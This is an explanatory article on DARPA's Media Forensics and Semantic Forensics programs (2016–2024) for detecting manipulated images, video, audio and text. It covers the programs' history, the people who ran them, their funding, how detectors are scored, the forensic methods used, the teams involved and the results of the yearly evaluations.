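# DARPA's Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics programs

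## Why DARPA funded media forensics, and who ran the programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, pays outside teams to do research with possible military uses. From 2016 to 2024 it ran two successive programs to detect altered or fabricated images, recordings and text. Media Forensics (MediFor) looked for signs of tampering in images and video. Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) added audio and text, and looked for errors of meaning, such as a news story that contradicts its own photographs.

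Both programs dealt with manipulated media, which are real images, recordings or texts that someone has altered, and synthetic media, which a computer model generates wholly or partly. A deepfake is media made or altered with deep learning, typically to show a person doing or saying something they never did. Deepfakes became the best-known example, but the first program began before the word existed and started with photo editing.

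### The problem in 2015

The US government used to get much of its imagery from systems it operated itself, so it could trust the pictures. Phones and cheap digital cameras then gave analysts a huge supply of images from strangers. DARPA's program page, *MediFor*, explains that even unskilled people could alter these images in ways that were hard to see. Intelligence agencies that followed groups like the Islamic State through social media needed to know which pictures to believe.

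The usual example was a photograph that Iran released in 2008, which purported to show a missile test. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* recounted in September 2015, when DARPA announced its plans, that the photograph ran on the front pages of American newspapers before anyone established that it was doctored. Many people were looking at that one picture, and an analyst with a few million pictures from social media would have had much less chance of catching a forgery.

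DARPA considered the existing methods too slow and incomplete. There were few commercial tools, so analysts relied on their own background and experience, which made the work "more art than science" in the agency's words. DARPA's *Tactical Technology*, a budget document from May 2017, describes the forensics of the time as labor intensive, with painstaking analysis needed to establish where an item came from and in what context. Each tool addressed only some aspects of authenticity, and no platform carried out a complete analysis.

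In Purdue University's *System might detect doctored images and videos for the military* (2016), Edward Delp, an engineering professor who led one of the MediFor teams, said that researchers had "little pieces" that did different parts of the job but no good way to connect them. Many of the tools also took too long to run on the tens of millions of images online.

DARPA knew from the start that an edited picture isn't necessarily misleading, since people usually edit pictures for fun or art. The agency therefore wanted a platform that would detect edits and also report how someone had altered an image and whether the change mattered for the analyst's intended use.

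### How a DARPA program works

DARPA mostly pays other people to do research. A program manager, who serves for a limited term, designs a program around a problem, selects the teams and directs them. The universities, companies and institutes that do the work are called performers.

The process starts with a public call for proposals, which DARPA calls a broad agency announcement. The MediFor call, *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), opened on 29 September 2015 and closed on 24 November, with a briefing for would-be bidders on 2 October. DARPA named David Doermann as the contact in an amended notice that month. The SemaFor call opened on 23 August 2019, and proposals were due on 21 November.

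A call divides the problem into technical areas, and teams bid for one area at a time. The slides that Matt Turek, SemaFor's first manager, showed to bidders give the clearest picture of how this works. Turek (2019), in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, set out four areas:

- Several teams would build the algorithms for detection (is the item fake?), attribution (does it come from where it purports to?) and characterization (did someone fake it with harmful intent?).
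- One team would combine those algorithms into a working system, merge their scores and explain the results to an analyst.
- One team would run the evaluations, which included producing or collecting the test media.
- Several teams would watch the public state of the art in fakery and turn new techniques into challenge problems for everyone else.

DARPA would not give the algorithm work and the integration work to the same institution, and the evaluator could do neither, because of an inherent conflict of interest, according to the slides. Challenge curators could take on other work, but they needed a plan for handling conflicts of interest if they also built detectors or the system.

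Turek planned SemaFor as a 48-month program with three phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. The media would get more complicated over the phases, from single news articles to collections of articles about one event. The evaluator would test the algorithms every eight months, with hackathons in between. DARPA (2019) promised "increasingly difficult challenge problems" when it announced the program.

MediFor also had an outside evaluator, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. According to NIST (2020), the evaluation work began without benchmark datasets, baseline results, or any information about how well the best existing methods performed. So in 2015 nobody could have said with much confidence how well media forensics worked, and a good part of what DARPA paid for with MediFor was a way to measure it.

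The last step is transition, DARPA's word for passing results to people who will use and maintain them. The budget documents list military operational commands and the intelligence community as recipients for MediFor. SemaFor's integration team had to seek out potential users early, and a strong bid would show that the bidder had already moved DARPA technology into operational use. Customers can also be companies. DARPA (2024) used one of the agency's programs as a case study in commercial strategy, with a major news outlet and a company that works with Hollywood as partners. Later the agency hired Aptima, which had led SemaFor's testing, to bring the technology to market, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

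### Doermann, Turek and Corvey

David Doermann joined DARPA as a program manager in late 2013 and started MediFor. He left the program in 2018, according to the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, who introduced him at a hearing on 13 June 2019 as MediFor's manager "until last year". Doermann testified at that hearing as a professor at the University at Buffalo and the director of its Artificial Intelligence Institute.

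Turek joined DARPA in July 2018 as a program manager in the Information Innovation Office, which handles computing and information research, so he took over MediFor that year, probably in the second half. He came from Kitware, where he had led a computer vision team, and before that he had worked on medical imaging and industrial inspection at GE Global Research. He has a doctorate in computer science from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* names him as MediFor's lead at a DARPA colloquium.

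Turek then started SemaFor while MediFor was finishing. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, he said MediFor had largely ended the year before. The article gives his title as acting deputy director of the office, a post he held from June to October 2021, which puts the end of MediFor in 2020.

The date of the second handover is less certain. Turek became the office's deputy director in May 2022, and DARPA's *Dr. Matt Turek* lists SemaFor among the programs he "previously managed". But the same page also lists him as presenting SemaFor at a DARPA event on 13 September 2022. On 26 October, the presenter was William (Wil) Corvey, according to DARPA's *Dr. William Corvey*. Corvey most likely took over between May and October 2022, and he ran the program until it ended in 2024.

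Corvey's background suited a program that had shifted from analyzing pixels to analyzing meaning. He has a doctorate in linguistics and cognitive science from the University of Colorado at Boulder, and he worked as a computational linguist for the Department of Defense before joining DARPA in June 2020. The DARPA biographies list Turek as deputy director and Corvey as a program manager as of 2022. Either may have changed jobs since, as may Doermann, whose Buffalo posts date from 2019.

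Doermann's testimony is the fullest account by any of the three of why the work seemed urgent. He told the committee that the speed of change had surprised him. When MediFor began, automated methods produced results "nowhere near what could be done manually" with desktop editing software. Five years later, free software could fully automate the process. His written version, Doermann (2019), in *Statement for the Record*, traces this to generative adversarial networks, a technique popularized in 2014 for training a model to produce realistic new images. By then, a high school student with an ordinary desktop computer and a graphics card could make a convincing fake video overnight.

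Although he had founded a detection program, Doermann was guarded about detection when he testified to Congress. He said some tools could reliably identify deepfakes in 2019, but only because their makers were trying to fool the eye and had not bothered to cover up trace evidence. He expected that to change, which means that a high score against the fakes of 2019 was weak evidence that a tool would catch later ones. In the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), he calls the contest a race that may never end and may never be won, with far more manipulators than detectors.

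He recommended giving individuals, the press and social media sites tools to check what they share. He also wanted platforms to run automated detection before content spreads, and to put warning labels on fakes they don't remove. He said the problem was social as well as technical, because people kept sharing thoroughly discredited fakes.

Since the planning of MediFor, he had lost sleep over the possibility that an adversary would someday fabricate an entire event, with images from several angles, video that seemed to come from different devices, and matching text. A tool that examines one image at a time is poorly suited to detecting this. Ten weeks after the hearing, DARPA opened the call for SemaFor. Turek's slides for bidders listed "Generated Events at Scale" among the expected threats, illustrated with an invented protest at the US Capitol in text, image, audio and video.

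### What the programs cost

DARPA's budget documents give yearly figures for MediFor. The 2016 figure comes from the May 2017 document and the rest from its successor, *Tactical Technology* (2018).

| Fiscal year | MediFor, $ million | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.000 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2017 | 19.079 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2018 | 28.879 | Planned |
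| 2019 | 23.000 | Requested |

That adds up to about $88 million over four years. The total is approximate because plans change. DARPA had expected to spend $22.5 million in 2017, for example, but spent $3.4 million less. The total also excludes fiscal year 2020, when the program was winding down. DARPA said it requested less for 2019 because development was ramping down and attention was moving to testing whether the tools were useful to the agencies that might adopt them.

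Purdue led a team of seven universities in the United States, Italy and Brazil that received a $4.4 million grant under MediFor, about a twentieth of the $88 million. Purdue's announcement says the team was one of several. Route Fifty's *DARPA targets doctored images* (2016) gave the grant amount as the total for the whole program, describing MediFor as a four-year, $4.4 million initiative.

The public figures for SemaFor's funding come from contract awards. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported awards in 2020 of $11.9 million each to Kitware and PAR Government Systems and $11 million to SRI International. These total $34.8 million, but the program had other performers, so the full amount was presumably much higher. When a bidder asked roughly what share of the money would go to the detection teams, DARPA replied in its *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019)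 that it would provide no information.

### Scoring a detector

A detector typically gives each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more suspicious. To get a yes or no answer, someone has to choose a threshold and call everything above it fake.

At a chosen threshold, a detector that examines 100 real images and 100 fake ones might flag 80 of the fakes and 10 of the real images. Its detection rate, the share of fakes caught, is then 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of real items wrongly flagged, is 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate (80%) and the share of real items correctly passed (90%), or 85%. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

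At a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 92 fakes and flag 25 real images, for a balanced accuracy of 83.5%. The user has accepted more false alarms to catch more fakes, and the detector is no better or worse. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. Turek's slides, for instance, give a human baseline of 60% detection on deepfakes but no false alarm rate, so it's hard to know how well those people did.

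AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To calculate it for 100 fake and 100 real images, an evaluator pairs every fake with every real image, which makes 10,000 pairs, and counts those in which the fake has the more suspicious score (a tie counts as half). If there are 9,000 such pairs, the AUC is 0.90. AUC suits a system that sorts media for review, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at a threshold chosen using different data.

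For SemaFor, Turek asked for 80% detection at 10% false alarms in the first phase, then 85% at 8%, then 90% at 5%. In balanced accuracy, those targets are 85%, 88.5% and 92.5%. The first target equals the baseline that the slides list for existing detectors on single images, but SemaFor teams had to reach it on whole news articles.

Even a detector that met the final target would leave an analyst with a lot of checking, because fakes are usually rarer in practice than in a test set. If 100 of 10,000 images are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images will flag 90 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real images. About 15% of those 585 flagged images are fake.

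## Media Forensics, 2016 to 2020: scoring the integrity of images and video

MediFor aimed to give every image or video an integrity score, which estimated how likely it was to be authentic. An analyst with a million pictures could then sort them by score and start with the lowest. Some teams wrote detectors that each looked for one kind of inconsistency, and other teams combined the results into the score.

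*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report that Turek co-wrote, sorts the evidence into three kinds. Digital integrity concerns the traces that cameras and software leave in a file. Physical integrity concerns whether the scene obeys the laws of physics, and semantic integrity concerns whether the item agrees with other sources of information.

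### Digital, physical and semantic evidence

Sensor noise is a good example of digital evidence. Because of small manufacturing flaws, the elements of a camera's sensor each respond to light a little differently. This leaves a faint, stable pattern in every picture the camera takes, known as photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, describes how an examiner can use it as a fingerprint:

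1. Take many pictures from the camera, subtract the visible content from each with a denoising filter, and average what remains. The average is the camera's pattern.
2. Apply the same kind of filter to the suspect picture.
3. Compare the two patterns region by region. A region with low correlation may have come from somewhere else.

The method works for any kind of local edit, since replacing part of a picture also removes the pattern there. But the examiner needs the camera or many of its pictures, and an analyst looking at a stranger's upload often has neither. The pattern is also weak, and leftover image content can easily obscure it.

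Methods that detect forgeries from compression traces don't need the camera that took the image. When someone edits part of a JPEG image and saves it again, signs of double compression appear everywhere except in the forged region. In Verdoliva's examples, though, these methods got much worse after slight recompression or after shrinking the image to 90% of its size, and social networks routinely recompress and shrink uploads.

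Analysts can test an image's physical integrity by checking its shadows. If the sun is the only light source, a line from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads toward the sun. In a photograph, all these lines should meet at one point, which may lie far outside the frame. If the lines for one person miss the point where the others meet, that person probably came from another picture. Turek's example of a physical inconsistency was a boat whose wake doesn't match its motion. Verdoliva found that skilled forgers increasingly avoided such mistakes, and by 2020 digital methods were far more common.

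MediFor researchers used weather data to check semantic integrity. As Turek explained in GovCIO Media & Research, they took photographs with accurate metadata, looked up the weather for each, and trained a neural network to estimate properties such as temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst can then compare the network's estimate for a suspect photograph with the weather records for the claimed time and place. This can expose a false caption on a genuine photograph, which would pass any test of sensor noise or shadows.

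### Combining the detectors

Fusion algorithms merged the results into one summary score per item, and a cloud-based prototype showed how to use that score to sort media on a large scale, according to GovCIO Media & Research. A simple average would often work badly. If a photograph gets 0.9 for compression traces and 0.1 for weather, and the sky is too overcast for a shadow test, the average is an unremarkable 0.5, although the weather result may be a strong sign of a false caption. The fusion algorithm therefore has to learn how much weight to give each detector for different sorts of image.

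Some detectors can't assess every image. A program that checks the lighting on faces is useless on a picture without faces, so NIST, which ran MediFor's tests, let systems opt out of items. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best system from the Purdue and Politecnico di Milano team had an AUC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance) when required to assess every image. Another of the team's systems reached 0.855 but gave results for only 63% of the images. On images altered by social media processing, a Kitware system reached 0.95 but gave results for only 27%.

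The fusion teams needed the detectors themselves for training, not just each detector's scores. From 2018, the company Data Machines therefore tested a way to accept detectors as packaged software and run them centrally. The image results NIST presented in 2020 are for separate detectors, so they don't show how much fusion added.

### Reconstructing a picture's history

An analyst may learn from an integrity score that a picture is suspicious, but not where its parts came from. Provenance analysis is an attempt to find the source images and the order of the edits. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (Moreira, Bharati and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a joke picture from a Reddit forum for photo editing. The background came from what the paper calls the host, a photograph of a man holding a shovel. Other photographs, the donors, supplied sharks and a paddle board.

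Their system first searches a pool of up to millions of images for ones related to the suspect picture. It indexes small, distinctive patches that remain recognizable after scaling, rotation or changes in contrast, and it spreads them across the picture so that small objects are covered too. Ordinary image search tends to find the host, which shares the whole background, and to miss a donor that supplied one small object. A donor may also be a composite whose own sources share nothing with the suspect picture, so the system searches repeatedly to reach images that are only indirectly related.

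It then groups near-identical images, works out which images could have produced which others, and draws a graph whose arrows show the edits. Moreira and colleagues avoided deep learning because it ran too slowly in their trials.

NIST scored these graphs by doubling the number of correct images and links, then dividing by the total number of images and links in the system's graph and the true one. For example, if both graphs have five images and four links, and the system gets four images and one link right, its score is 2 × (4 + 1) / (9 + 9), or about 0.56.

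Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, report that the top team found 90% of the related images within its first 300 results, from a pool of about a million. The team's graphs of how the images were related scored 0.57 overall, with 0.79 for the images but only 0.29 for the links. The systems could find most of the related images but were poor at working out which images were derived from which. *Learning Transformation-Aware Embeddings for Image Forensics* (2020) gives averages of about 14 images per graph for two of DARPA's datasets. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) reports that the direction of an edit is still hard to determine.

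### Modeling how one person moves

A different approach suits politicians and other people whom forgers are especially likely to impersonate. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, were concerned that an average person could now make a video of a world leader confessing to a crime. A person-of-interest model, the defense that grew out of this work, captures how one individual moves while speaking:

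1. Collect about an hour of video that definitely shows the real person.
2. Measure the position of the head and the movements of the face throughout. Researchers describe facial movements with "action units", a standard set of small motions such as raising the inner eyebrows.
3. Train a model on the patterns typical of that person, who might, for example, tend to tilt their head when they frown.
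4. Take the same measurements from the suspect clip and check how well they fit the model.

A face swap puts the target's face on an actor's movements, so the clip can look like the target but move like the actor. The model learns only from authentic video, so it doesn't need examples from the software that made the fake. Christodorescu and colleagues report that such models could distinguish the real person from impersonators, deepfakes, and deepfakes that used an impersonator.

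The method does little for ordinary people, who don't have enough suitable video online. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), which builds on Agarwal's technique, calls it practical only for a few world leaders. The paper also warns that mannerisms depend on context. A leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview, so a model trained on one may misclassify the other. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the models need to handle more camera angles and include gestures, posture and speech.

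### The teams

Edward Delp's team at Purdue University worked on detection. Purdue's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* lists its partners as Notre Dame, New York University, the University of Southern California, Siena, the Politecnico di Milano and Campinas in Brazil. The provenance system described above came from Notre Dame and Campinas. GRIP-UNINA, a university research group in Naples, worked on DiSPARITY, a MediFor project that applied deep learning to all three kinds of integrity. The group also developed deepfake detectors that, unlike person-of-interest models, work for any subject.

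Teams from Kitware, SRI International, Honeywell, the University of Maryland and Mayachitra, a small company in Santa Barbara, entered detectors in the 2020 test. A few outside researchers could also take part in the yearly tests, so the entrants were not necessarily all DARPA contractors.

PAR Government and the University of Colorado Denver produced most of the test media, with help from Rank One, Drexel, Michigan and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They employed skilled photo and video editors. In *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets*, Guan, Delgado and colleagues (2021) explain that the detection teams could give advice but not supply test data, because they might have made the fakes too simple or tuned their detectors to fakes they already knew.

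The editors recorded every step with PAR's Journaling Tool because edits are nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. In one example, an editor pasted a polar bear into a photograph and duplicated an umbrella. The journal stores each intermediate picture, the operation that produced it, and a mask of the changed pixels. NIST designed the tasks, turned the journals into test sets and answer keys, and scored the results.

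### What the yearly tests found

NIST started in 2016 with about 1,100 practice images, in which each fake had only one kind of edit, and then ran a full test every year. The tests could not cover every possible sequence of edits. The journals listed about 70 editing operations, and the average fake in 2019 combined about four. Fiscus and colleagues calculated that testing every sequence of four, with 125 examples at each of two settings, would take six billion images, which they called "laughably over execution budget". Instead, human editors made realistic fakes, and software generated more by varying or imitating their work.

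| Year | Test images | Test videos | Images in the provenance pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,000 | 360 | 1 million |
| 2018 | 17,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2019 | 16,000 | 1,500 | 2 million |
| 2020 | 20,000 | 1,421 to 2,500 | 2 million |

These are the open test sets. NIST's documents give different numbers of videos for 2020. NIST also kept hidden test sets and ran the teams' software on them itself.

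Twenty-five teams took part in 2018, though none entered every task. Besides manipulation detection and the two provenance tasks, they could try to determine whether one image contained part of another (splice detection), or whether a picture came from a particular event, such as a hurricane or an air show. Other challenges covered matching media to cameras and detecting the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs). The table gives the best AUC for each task that appears in both years' results.

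| Task | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Manipulated videos, without metadata | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Splice detection | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Event verification | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Matching images to cameras | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The test media changed each year, and NIST kept adding new kinds of manipulation, so a flat score doesn't necessarily mean the detectors stopped improving. Participation also varied, and only one team, Kitware, entered splice detection in 2020.

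At a false alarm rate of 5%, the video system with an AUC of 0.92 caught only 27% of the manipulated videos, so the AUC makes video look like a bigger success than it was. A system from the University of Florence that could also read the files' metadata caught 94%. But Verdoliva points out that a skilled forger can alter metadata, and that social networks routinely delete it.

Detectors were much worse at showing where an edit was. NIST compared their masks of the edited areas with the true masks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best image scores were 0.26 in 2018 and 0.25 in 2020. For locating when in a video an edit occurred, the best average in 2020 was 0.003. DARPA had wanted a platform that would report how someone had altered an image. Judging by these scores, an analyst would often have received a warning with little evidence to support it.

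As far as Lee and colleagues knew, the GAN challenge was the first of its kind. The best AUC was 0.79 for images and 0.74 for videos. The researchers advise caution about these scores because the fakes also contained ordinary edits, so a detector could have flagged a fake for a color adjustment and missed the GAN manipulation.

### The generalization gap

The top-scoring image detector of 2020 shows how misleading a developer's own test can be. *Holistic Image Manipulation Detection using Pixel Cooccurrence Matrices* (Nataraj, Goebel and colleagues, 2021) describes this detector, Mayachitra's system. Each pixel has a brightness value from 0 to 255 in red, green and blue. For each color, the system fills a 256-by-256 table, where row *i*, column *j* holds the number of times a pixel of value *i* is next to one of value *j*. It makes separate tables for horizontal and vertical neighbors, six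 in all, and a neural network learns how editing changes them.

The team trained the network on 90% of a collection of 59,774 images from the program and used the remaining 10% to check it. The AUC, the share of pairs of real and fake images that the detector ranked correctly, was above 0.99 on both parts but 0.77 on NIST's 2020 test. Adding more than 37,000 images from earlier years' tests to the training data raised the NIST score to 0.81, the highest when NIST announced the results.

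The likely reason is that the 10% came from the same collection as the 90%, with the same sources and editing habits. The team had not achieved generalization, the ability to handle edits and sources absent from the training data. The problem went well beyond Mayachitra. Verdoliva describes trained detectors that were about 94% accurate in a 2013 competition, but notes that performance can fall close to chance on unrelated data.

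Mayachitra's detector also did best on the edits that matter least to an intelligence analyst. Its AUC was 0.94 for images with normalized brightness but 0.73 for splices, where someone has pasted in part of another picture. A small pasted object barely changes counts taken over the whole image. Averaging the detector with two variants, one for horizontal neighbors and one for vertical, raised the overall AUC only from 0.81 to 0.82. All three relied on much the same evidence, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, as MediFor set out to do.

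After the program ended, NIST continued with a public version, the *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, which was free to enter but offered no funding. Its leaderboard lists Mayachitra first for manipulated images, with an AUC of 0.99 in June 2021. The only other team with a score on that task scored 0.62 at best. The 0.99 is weak evidence of progress, however, because the test reused the 2019 images, and Mayachitra had already trained on the answers to the 2019 test for its 2020 entry.

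The challenge held its last listed workshop in November 2023 and has since closed. The datasets may have been more useful than the leaderboard. Guan and colleagues report that more than 300 people at 150 organizations were using the datasets by 2021.

### The arms race

Even a detector that generalizes well may not stay useful for long. In *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?*, Boneh, Grotto and colleagues (2019) mention MediFor by name and argue that detection is "likely to be a losing battle or at best a stalemate", because a forger can retrain a GAN against a better detector once it is released. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes fakes, and a discriminator, which tries to spot them, and the generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. One early detector looked for unnatural blinking, for example, and Boneh and colleagues expected it to lead to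 deepfakes that blink properly.

The argument holds only if the forger can learn enough about the detector quickly and retraining takes less effort than inventing a new detector. Secrecy would slow the forger's learning, but Turek wanted the tools to become widely available, which makes them easier to study. The three kinds of integrity gave him a better reply, since a forger who has learned to fool a pixel detector still has to get the shadows and the weather right. Many forgers also lack the skill to retrain anything. MediFor charted which adversaries could use which techniques, but Christodorescu and colleagues still saw a need to quantify such threats.

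Boneh and colleagues didn't think other technical defenses would solve the problem either. Cameras could sign their recordings cryptographically, but a forger could play a fake on a screen and film it with an approved camera. They concluded that technology had to be combined with public policy, international norms and better public understanding of these systems.

Turek took a similar view. In GovCIO Media & Research, he compared detection to spam filtering, which is useful even though some spam always gets through. He said that technical tools "don't solve the entirety of the problem", and that society also needed policy and a public able to view media with appropriate skepticism. That skepticism may be the hardest to achieve because, as Boneh and colleagues point out, people seek out material that confirms what they already think.

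## Semantic Forensics, 2020 to 2024: errors of meaning, source and intent

With SemaFor, DARPA tried to escape the race between forgers and pixel detectors by looking for mistakes that are harder to fix. DARPA's *SemaFor*, the program's official page, gives mismatched earrings in a generated face as an example of a semantic error. A face generator learns from data what faces look like, but it has no rule that earrings usually come in pairs. A forger has to get every such detail right because the defender needs to find only one or a few mistakes.

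### The argument for looking at meaning

DARPA used "semantic" broadly. In its answers to bidders, it defined semantic information as higher-level elements such as words, signs and objects, together with their relationships to each other and to the real world. Semantic errors could include events in an impossible order or a speech that was out of character for the speaker. Software could learn what was normal, or experts could write the rules. DARPA was most interested in errors that a forger could fix only with much better algorithms, more training data or more computing power.

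DARPA wanted to move beyond sensor noise and similar statistical fingerprints because it considered them "relatively easy for a skilled adversary to mask". According to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019), the agency would not accept proposals that used them.

The argument has some force because small chances of error add up. Suppose a fake news story contains 50 details that software can check, and the forger gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only about 8% of such stories will have all 50 details right.

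But running more checks also produces more false alarms. If each of the 50 checks wrongly flags 1% of real stories, about 40% of real stories will fail at least one check. To meet SemaFor's final target of 5% false alarms, each check could wrongly flag only about one real story in a thousand. The defender could instead require several errors before calling a story fake, but that would let a forger make some errors without being caught.

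Real media has plenty of oddities too. People sometimes wear mismatched earrings, and reporters sometimes get the weather wrong. Software can also transcribe speech or signs incorrectly and then flag a contradiction that isn't there. In his slides, Turek asked bidders how their systems would recognize such false inconsistencies.

### Checking a story against its pictures

The slides present the invented protest at the US Capitol as a news story by Bob Smith of "NewsWire". It reports that a "vast, violent group" gathered on a rainy spring day to protest cuts in Social Security. An image, a video and an audio recording go with the text. The planned system would check the story roughly like this:

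1. Extract the people, objects, places and events from each part of the story.
2. Work out which of them are the same. The "group" in the text, for example, should be the crowd in the video.
3. Convert everything to a common form, such as a graph of entities and their attributes, so that software can compare words with pictures.
4. Look for conflicts. The word "protest" fits all the media. "Violent group" doesn't, and in the recording a speaker welcomes a cheering crowd on "this beautiful spring day".

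Like MediFor's weather check, this could expose a false text attached to genuine pictures and recordings.

The slides call the example notional, however, and it illustrates DARPA's goal rather than an existing capability. Turek listed several difficulties: each medium may contain only part of the story, training data is limited, and the system needs knowledge from outside the story. A photograph of a calm crowd, for instance, doesn't rule out violence an hour later.

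### Source and intent

Detection was only one of three tasks, along with attribution and characterization. An analyst needs evidence for each answer, since a bare score gives no reason to believe it. In the protest story, the evidence would look like this:

| Task | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has someone manipulated or generated the item? | The text describes violence, but the other media don't support it |
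| Attribution | Does it come from its stated source? | Smith is a technology reporter, the vocabulary suggests another writer, and NewsWire uses images differently |
| Characterization | Did someone fake it with harmful intent? | There are many inconsistencies, an unsupported use of "violent", and a false link to a credible news organization |

Attribution matters because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a government's legal authority to respond to a fake may depend on who made it. For example, an agency might be allowed to act against a foreign military but not against a citizen of its own country, so it could be certain that a video was fake and still not know what it was allowed to do.

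The evidence in the table suggests that Smith didn't write the story, but it doesn't identify who did, which that agency would need to know. Turek defined attribution only as checking whether the stated source was correct, although his slides also listed "unique source fingerprints" among the desired capabilities. Finding the real author is much harder because the system needs samples of that author's work for comparison, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to provide them.

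Characterization becomes more important as synthetic media becomes common, because most of it is harmless and analysts need to find the rest. The slides define malicious intent as falsifying media to create a negative reaction in the real world, for example by making a story more polarizing and more likely to go viral. The planned models would therefore estimate polarization, virality and impact. Those estimates are at best indirect evidence of intent, since satire can be polarizing and a careless reporter can write "violent" without meaning to deceive.

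DARPA wanted the system to rank items by degree of malice with 70% accuracy in the first phase, 80% in the second and 85% in the third. No public result seems to show whether any team met these targets. Christodorescu and colleagues give a score for detection but none for characterization, and DARPA's program page describes only what the characterization algorithms "will" do.

Secrecy may be part of the reason. Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* reports that the agency planned to treat program activities as controlled technical information, which contractors may not share freely even though it isn't classified. The basic algorithms were exempt unless someone trained them for a specific government purpose.

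### The teams and their contracts

DARPA (2021) named the teams on 2 March 2021, several months after the first contracts. They covered the four technical areas of the 2019 call:

| Technical area | Lead organizations |
|---|---|
| Detection, attribution and characterization algorithms | Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International, University of California, Berkeley |
| Explanation and the prototype system | Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories |
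| Data and evaluation | PAR Government Systems |
| Threats and challenge problems | Accenture Federal Services, Google with Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, Systems & Technology Research |

Each algorithm team was a small group of organizations. Kitware had seven subcontractors, including Columbia University and the University of Illinois, for a system called Semantic Information Defender (Kitware, 2021). The system was supposed to confirm or refute an item's stated source and draw "subtle distinctions of intent". GRIP-UNINA, the Naples group from MediFor, had similar aims for its SemaFor project, DISCOVER.

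On the threat teams, Google advised on disinformation on large internet platforms, and New York University provided a link to the wider media industry. Accenture assessed whether SemaFor would be useful to the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which led work against foreign disinformation. NVIDIA contributed algorithms for generating media. Systems & Technology Research received its contract on 7 August 2020, according to SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024).

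Lockheed Martin had the largest contract whose value is public. ExecutiveBiz put the initial award at $14.8 million. Keller's *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* reports that a later order brought the total to $37.2 million, with the work due to finish by October 2026. This total is more than the original awards to Kitware, PAR and SRI combined. HigherGov, a contracting database, shows that DARPA extended PAR's contract to the end of 2024 but reduced its maximum value to $11.2 million. The four contracts come to about $71 million, not counting those of the other seven lead organizations.

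### The StyleGAN3 experiment

NVIDIA's participation allowed an unusually well-controlled test of detectors on a generator absent from their training data. Detectors often fail on such generators, as the MediFor tests had shown. Once a generator's images are all over the internet, it's hard to prove that a detector's training data contains none of them. In 2021, NVIDIA had a new image generator, StyleGAN3, whose code it had not yet released.

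NVIDIA gave forensic researchers a test set of images generated by StyleGAN3 and 27,000 unreleased real images (Luebke, *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*, 2021). The real images came from the same collection as the 70,000 public photographs that NVIDIA had used to develop the generator.

The best results came from a DARPA-funded team at the Politecnico di Milano. *Detecting GAN-Generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which covered human faces, faces from works of art, and animal faces. The fakes came from two versions of StyleGAN3, and some of the human faces had also been resized and compressed. Teams could train on any data except the real images in the test and anything made with StyleGAN3.

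The Milan detector had an AUC of 0.9995, so it almost always ranked a fake above a real image. Christodorescu and colleagues report the result as above 0.99, achieved without training data from the new architecture or knowledge of it. They add that NVIDIA held back StyleGAN3 until the detectors were available, then released both on the same day.

Turek is a co-author of that account and started the program it praises, so it isn't an independent assessment. Luebke's account supports the main point, that the tests took place before NVIDIA released the code. But both accounts present the experiment at its best, and other detectors did less well:

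- Kitware (2021) gives an AUC of 0.92 for its detector on the same test data.
- GAN-Scanner, a face detector from the University of Maryland, was up to 95% accurate according to Luebke. Yacoob, in *GAN-Scanner*, reports much lower figures for its two versions, which caught 60% and 83% of the StyleGAN3 fakes. They wrongly flagged 7% and 13% of NVIDIA's unreleased photographs. After rescaling and compression, they caught only 42 to 43% and 65 to 67% of the fakes.

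Yacoob's figures are for GAN-Scanner as it stood in early 2021, and Yacoob mentions later improvements, which may explain part of the difference.

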